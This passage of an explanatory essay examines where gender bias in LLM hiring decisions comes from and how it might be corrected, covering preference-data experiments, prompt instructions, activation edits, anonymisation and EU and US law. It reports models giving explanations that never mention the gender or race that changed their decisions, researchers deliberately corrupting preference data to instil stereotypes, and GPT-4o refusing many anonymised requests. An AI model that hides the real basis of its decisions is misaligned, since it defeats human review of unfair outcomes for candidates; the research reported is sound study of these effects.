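| Grouped by pre-trained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Grouped by instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |

Models with the same pre-training were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with about 4% for models with the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pre-training is the main source of these biases. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. The figures favour pre-training, but the groups overlap a good deal, and some biases were near zero with one random seed and much larger with another.

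The biases often did not appear until fine-tuning. One test measured how much a model's judgement of a logically valid argument depended on whether the conclusion was believable. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After their original fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones. The direction of this bias therefore depended mainly on the pre-trained model.

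If gender bias works the same way, comparing checkpoints could be misleading. A gender preference might appear only after SFT, yet its direction could depend on something the model learned in pre-training. The increase in female characters that Gadhia and colleagues found after SFT would then not prove that the SFT data favoured women.

The result may not carry over to gender bias. Developers train models on how to treat women and men, but have little motive to train them on how to judge believable conclusions. The instruction data in this experiment also involved no preference training. Finally, OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in their pre-training text, so although the experiment separates the stages of training, it can't separate the effect of the pre-training data from that of the model's design.

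Steed and colleagues found that bias depended more on the fine-tuning data, while Itzhak and colleagues found that it depended more on pre-training. The results may differ because the fine-tuning in the first study was closer to the test. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on a very large set of biographies for the same task they tested it on, whereas probably few of the instructions in Tulu-2 or Flan, which Itzhak and colleagues used, were about cognitive biases. An assistant's post-training probably includes few examples of choosing between CVs, so its bias in hiring may depend more on pre-training, unless general lessons about discrimination carry over.

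### Adding stereotypes to the preference data

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to hiring. Each prompt described a person and asked the model to recommend either a job in which at least 90% of workers are women or one in which at most 10% are. The researchers presented each person once as a woman and once as a man. A model that ignored gender would make the stereotypical recommendation half the time.

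They started with 400 pairs of answers in which a language model had chosen the better recommendation according to a set of written principles. Then they deliberately corrupted these choices. Whenever the preferred answer went against the stereotype, they reversed the preference with probability *q*. If a share *a* of the preferences were stereotypical at the start, the expected share afterwards is

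*a* + (1 − *a*)*q*.

With *a* = 55% and *q* = 0.4, for example, 73% of the preferences become stereotypical. The researchers used six values of *q* from 0 to 1, so they could see whether more bias in the data led to more bias in the model.

The researchers used the corrupted pairs to train reward models, which score answers. They used these models to pick the better answer to each of 2,000 new prompts, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B on the chosen answers. As *q* rose, the fine-tuned models recommended the stereotypical job more often. They also became more likely to recommend to women films that women rate more highly, and to men films that men rate more highly, although none of the altered data concerned films.

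Biased preference data can therefore create gender stereotypes in an assistant, and these can spread to other subjects. A few hundred biased judgements about one kind of task were enough to start this. This makes it more plausible that biased preferences about stories or advice could affect how a model treats job candidates.

The same biased preferences had much less effect with another kind of reward model, which scored each answer on 89 written criteria and added up the weighted scores. One criterion measured whether the model treated comparable people differently, but none recorded which gender benefited, so the reward model had no direct way to learn a preference for stereotypical answers. The finished models' recommendations hardly changed as *q* rose. This gives some support to the view that bias comes from how a model learns, since nearly the same biased judgements produced a strong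 stereotype with one method and almost none with the other. But the comparison was not quite even, because Gaebler and colleagues fitted the criteria-based model on half as many corrupted pairs, together with unaltered preferences from other tasks, which may have diluted the bias.

The type of post-training may also matter. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization for controlling gender bias in Llama 3.1 8B. According to its subtitle, preference learning fails and supervision succeeds. So even if new preference data leaves the bias unchanged, supervised fine-tuning data might still change it.

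### The missing experiment on hiring

Recommending a job to a person is different from choosing between two people for a job. Gaebler and colleagues taught the models to link women with female-typed jobs and men with male-typed ones, which affects the slope. They did not try to teach a general preference for women, which is the hiring-audit finding that most needs explaining. They also added the bias themselves, so their results show what preference data can do, but not how the data used to train existing assistants affected them.

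Researchers could use Olmo 3 to test directly whether changing the post-training data changes the bias. They could swap the gendered words and names in the supervised fine-tuning and preference data, in both the users' requests and the answers, and repeat the post-training from the same base model. They would then ask the original and retrained assistants to choose between the same pairs of CVs. Repeating only the post-training would take far less computing than training a model from scratch.

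If the original assistant preferred women because of how its post-training data treats them, an assistant trained only on swapped data should prefer men by a similar amount. One trained on both versions should have little preference either way. If all three preferred women equally, the cause would probably be the base model or clues to gender that the swap missed.

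## Whether instructions or internal edits remove the bias

Only a model's developer can retrain it on altered data. An employer who finds a gender gap in a finished model can usually change only the prompt, and the obvious first step is to tell the model to ignore gender. Researchers have also tried editing a model's internal activity while it reads a CV. Which correction works is weaker evidence of where the bias came from than it seems.

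### Telling the model to ignore gender

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction in a Japanese setting. They took 60 anonymised American CVs from the *JobFair* dataset, half from finance and half from healthcare, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert them to the standard Japanese format. Each CV appeared under 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. The finance candidates applied for finance manager and secretary jobs, and the healthcare candidates applied for doctor and nurse jobs. Five models, prompted in Japanese, scored every application from 1 to 10.

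Women's overall scores were 0.16 points higher on average. The gap was largest in GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The paper describes all five models as biased, but the bias in Llama 3.3 70B was not statistically significant until the researchers added the instruction.

Women also scored 0.14 points higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture, although they hold only about 11% of management posts in Japan. A model that had only learned who runs Japanese companies would probably have favoured men. Hoffstedde and colleagues suggest that the models apply a generic preference for diversity. But the CVs described American careers, so this is a weak test of what the models have learned about Japan.

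Unlike most audits, this one found little sign that women do better in jobs where more women work. Their advantage, in standard deviations of the difference between paired scores, was 0.17 for nurses, 0.21 for finance managers, 0.22 for doctors and 0.26 for secretaries. Four jobs are too few to show that the usual pattern is missing in Japan, but the preference for women was clearly not limited to jobs typically associated with women.

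The models were told to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. The average gap fell from 0.162 points to 0.137, a change that could be due to chance. In the main statistical model, the estimated change is −0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.068 to +0.021). So the instruction did not remove the gap, though it could have reduced it by as much as two fifths. The gap shrank somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 and grew in Llama.

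In a third condition, a program replaced every name with a placeholder, and the gap all but disappeared. Hoffstedde and colleagues treat this as evidence that names carry the gender signal. That is true of their experiment by design, because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions. Two side effects are more informative. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. The other models gave the two versions different scores in about 17% of pairs, even though the prompts were now identical and the temperature was 0. Those random differences had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, so chance could easily affect one candidate's score more than gender did.

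Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording, but other instructions have done no better. In *Automating inequality?*, asking the models to be neutral changed little, while asking them to favour women overcorrected badly. Carlos Carrasco Farré, commenting on that study for SMC España, says in his experience many companies rely on such instructions.

Gerszberg and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt on older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. One asked the model to give reasons, and the other cited the company's values of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" and asked for fair evaluation. Neither reliably reduced the gender gap. Asking for reasons mainly made the models stricter, cutting the chance of being hired by 15% to 40%. The additions worked best on recommended pay, the one outcome that favoured men. A statement about diversity may push a model to favour women instead of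 treating candidates equally, which would narrow the gap in pay but widen it in hiring. The experiment was not designed to test this.

### Gaps that a bare prompt hides

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring. One explicitly prohibited both favouring and harming disadvantaged groups. The models read real CVs for IT jobs, with names and pronouns that signalled gender and race (Black or White), and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get an interview.

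With a bare prompt, the instructions seemed to work. Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might well include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, and gaps appeared in favour of women and Black candidates. The table gives the gender gap in four open models in percentage points, calculated from the published acceptance rates and averaged over the four instructions. A minus sign means men did better. The last column shows the effect of an internal edit.

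| Model | Bare prompt | With Meta's company text | With Meta's text and the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

The paper's headline figure of differences up to 12% fits the race gap in Mistral Small, which averaged 11.6 points. The gender gaps were generally smaller, and Gemma 2 had almost none. In the commercial models, Meta's text raised the gender gap from 1.1 to 4.9 points in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.7 to 2.6 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. In GPT-4o it rose from 3.8 to 6.1, so the instructions had not eliminated that model's gender gap even with a bare prompt.

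Part of the increase in the gap comes from the lower acceptance rate. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates with the bare prompt, which left few borderline cases where gender could change the decision, but only 40% with Meta's text. At 40%, a gap of 6.8 points is a difference of about 0.28 in log-odds. The same difference at 87% would produce a gap of roughly 3 points. Since the actual gap with the bare prompt was close to zero, the company text seems to have brought out a preference as well as creating more borderline cases.

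Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about people from all backgrounds from the text of Meta's careers page, since these might have prompted the models to favour women, and found gaps of similar size. Text from Palantir's careers page also produced a preference for women and Black candidates. Cutting the word "diversity" from prompts therefore can't be relied on to remove the bias.

### Whether the models' reasoning mentioned gender

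Asking the commercial models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before their verdict changed the gap unpredictably. With Meta's text, the gap was 1.0 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.8 in GPT-4o. When the prompt also told the models to accept only about the top 10% of candidates, both gaps rose to 7.8 points.

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' reasoning. They searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, in conditions where the decisions showed a significant gap. They also found no mention in the reasoning for 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4, a model that can reason at greater length, changed its decision when the candidate's demographics changed.

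In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated the same CV under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It described her government experience as transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected him, citing his mostly government and military experience and an outdated CV format. The two names differ in race as well as gender, so this example can't show which one affected the decisions. A manager who read only one of the explanations would have no reason to suspect that race or gender had affected the decision.

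### How to edit gender out of a model's activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers often find that a concept such as gender corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. Karvonen and Marks located the gender direction separately at each layer and made every candidate neutral along it.

1. They ran the model on invented decision scenarios about men and about women, and calculated the average activation for each group, *m* and *f*.
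2. They subtracted *f* from *m*, divided each number by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives the gender direction, *u*.
3. They found the point halfway between the two groups along that direction, *b* = ½(*m* · *u* + *f* · *u*).
4. While the model read a real CV, they replaced every activation *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

Because *u* has a length of 1, *v*′ · *u* equals *b*. Suppose the male scenarios average 3 along the gender direction and the female ones average −1, so the midpoint, *b*, is 1. A CV at 2.6 and a CV at −0.8 would both move to 1, and anything at right angles to the gender direction would stay the same. Karvonen and Marks did the same for race. They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero had badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

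The edit requires no retraining or changes to the weights. It also carried over from short invented scenarios to full-length CVs, although earlier work had found that such edits generalised poorly. With text from General Motors and a demand for only the best candidates, the average gender gap in the four open models fell from 1.6–3.5 points to at most about 1 point in either direction.

Averaged over the four instructions, bias was always below 2.5% after the edit, as the abstract says, but this was not true for every instruction. With the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, Gemma 3 12B's gap in women's favour rose from 3.6 points to 5.4 after the edit. With the longest instruction, a gap of 0.5 points in women's favour became one of 3.2 points in men's. Each of these figures comes from about 222 pairs, so one changed decision moves it by almost half a point. Some of the variation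 is probably noise, but the results for individual instructions still matter because an employer would use only one prompt.

The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. With Meta's text, Gemma 3 12B accepted 52% of men and 55% of women before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards. Mistral Small accepted fewer of both. Removing a three-point gap does not require accepting so many more candidates of both genders, so the edit must have affected something else too, although Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the models' scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest drop for Gemma 3 12B.

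### From a remedy to an origin

The edit worked by removing information about gender when the model made its decision. A model needs that information to prefer women, whether the preference came from warm descriptions of women on the web, from preference data, or from a habit of breaking ties by whatever feature stands out. All three positions on the origin therefore predict that the edit would work, and its success shows where the model carries the bias but not where it learned it.

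The failure of instructions to remove the bias doesn't settle where it comes from either. Someone who blames pre-training can say that a sentence in the prompt can't override associations learned from trillions of tokens. Someone who blames post-training can say that the instruction resembles the training examples that taught the model to favour women, so it may even trigger the same behaviour. And if gender only breaks ties, telling the model to be fair doesn't give it another way to break them. Hoffstedde and colleagues suggest that their results point to a general property of alignment, but they tested only finished assistants and acknowledge that the design can't establish a cause.

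A model that shows no gap in its decisions may still have the association. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for an internal signal of competence by comparing activations for sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for a beginner's. Pushing Gemma 2 9B's activations away from expertise cut its hiring rate on IT CVs from 78% to 53%. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but the researchers report that the internal signals did.

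Their evidence on gender is thin. In a separate test with professional questions, the paper's text describes hidden gender effects, but a caption reports no significant gender differences. If the general finding holds, though, a base model could treat men and women alike in its answers and still contain a gender association that post-training later activates.

Researchers could use these two methods to test where the bias originates. They would find the gender direction at each Olmo 3 checkpoint, move the activations along it, and measure how much the competence signal and the verdict change. If the base model already linked women with competence, that would strongly support the pre-training view. If the link appeared only after SFT, that would favour post-training, though the direction of the bias could still depend on something the model had learned earlier.

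### Who can correct the bias

If the bias comes from the training corpus, the people who select and filter that text can best prevent it. Few people do this work, and each attempt could require another expensive training run. Developers can also apply methods such as counterfactual data augmentation later, but these must then counteract what the model has already learned.

A developer can correct a bias from post-training more easily than one from pretraining, by changing the examples or preferences and repeating a much shorter stage. If the bias comes from how the model chooses between similar candidates, an employer may be able to remove much of it by scoring CVs separately or allowing ties. An employer can also make the bias worse, since adding a company description or asking for the top 10% can bring out a gap that the developer never saw.

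A correction can work at a different stage from the one that caused the problem. The edit by Karvonen and Marks reduced the gap even though no one knew where the gap came from. But the edit requires access to a model's activations. An employer or software firm can apply it to an open model such as Gemma, but only the developer can apply it to a model that customers use over the internet. Karvonen and Marks therefore tested it on the four open models and not on Claude, Gemini or GPT-4o. For most customers using those three models, an instruction is still the easiest option, although the evidence that it works is poor.

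### Why removing names can fail

Removing names is the other correction any employer can make. It worked perfectly in Japan because the CVs were otherwise identical for men and women. Real CVs differ in other ways, and Gaebler and colleagues found that models could infer gender even without names and pronouns.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, tried to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the wording. They made male and female versions of each of 2,484 CVs for six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions. A woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the equivalent man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Five models, each tested in two recruiter roles, estimated average salaries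 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations.

In a further experiment with 300 of the CVs and four models, the researchers varied the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptions. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap. The descriptions accounted for the rest, so deleting every name, title and pronoun would have left about two fifths to two thirds of the gap.

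Those proportions won't carry over directly to real applications, because the researchers chose stereotypical descriptions. Some of the wording may also affect pay for reasons other than gender, since a technical lead and a people manager can be different jobs with different salaries. Even so, an employer who hides names should test whether the gap between real men and women shrinks rather than assume it does.

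The internal edit may have an advantage over instructions when the clues to race or gender are indirect. Karvonen and Marks removed names and listed membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced that gap, even though its race direction was derived from other clues. Nobody has reported a similar test for gender, such as one using a women's college.

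### How an average can hide the gap

An audit can miss the bias if it combines jobs where the model favors men with jobs where it favors women. Suppose 100 equally qualified men and 100 equally qualified women apply for each of two jobs. The model selects 50 men and 35 women for the first job, and 35 men and 50 women for the second. Overall it selects 85 of the 200 men and 85 of the 200 women, so the adverse impact ratio is 1. Within each job the ratio is 0.70, below the four-fifths threshold.

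Carrasco Farré therefore argues that audits under European law should examine each occupation separately. However, dividing the same applications among many jobs leaves fewer in each and makes every estimate less certain. Correspondence experiments reduce this problem, since an employer can generate as many matched pairs for each job as the budget allows. The auditor should also use the employer's own prompt, given how much the company text changed the results for Mistral Small.

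### European and American law

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, such as automated job matching and ranking. The current text of the Act, on the Commission's *Article 10* page, requires examination of the training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

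These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk systems of this type. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. An employer could therefore keep using an older screening tool for years without these rules applying to it.

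The focus on data suits a tool like Amazon's, which learned from the company's own skewed CVs, better than it suits a general-purpose model. A firm that builds screening software on someone else's model may not have access to the corpus or the preference data, and even a full inspection might find nothing wrong. Word counts in Olmo 3's SFT data did not explain the rise in female characters. Data used for testing is more promising, because matched CVs can reveal a gap whatever its source. The regulation recognises that bias can also result from how organisations use a system.

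Under US disparate-impact law, which is part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a hiring practice that selects one sex at a substantially lower rate, even if nobody intended it. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, an applicant can win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refused to adopt. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but his order did not change the statute, and applicants can still sue.

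A court applying this test doesn't need to know whether a bias came from pre-training or post-training. When GPT-4o was given Meta's text and told to choose the top 10%, it accepted 16.1% of the men and 23.9% of the women, averaged over the four instructions, a ratio of 0.67. If an employer's real applicants produced the same figures, the employer would have to justify the tool, and the developer's explanation of the bias's origin would not be a defence.

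The two systems overlap. European employment law forbids indirect sex discrimination, which concerns outcomes, and US law forbids treating an individual differently because of sex, as in the *Manhart* pension case. But under the AI Act, the supplier must look for the cause before the tool reaches an employer, while a disparate-impact claim usually begins after applicants have lost out.
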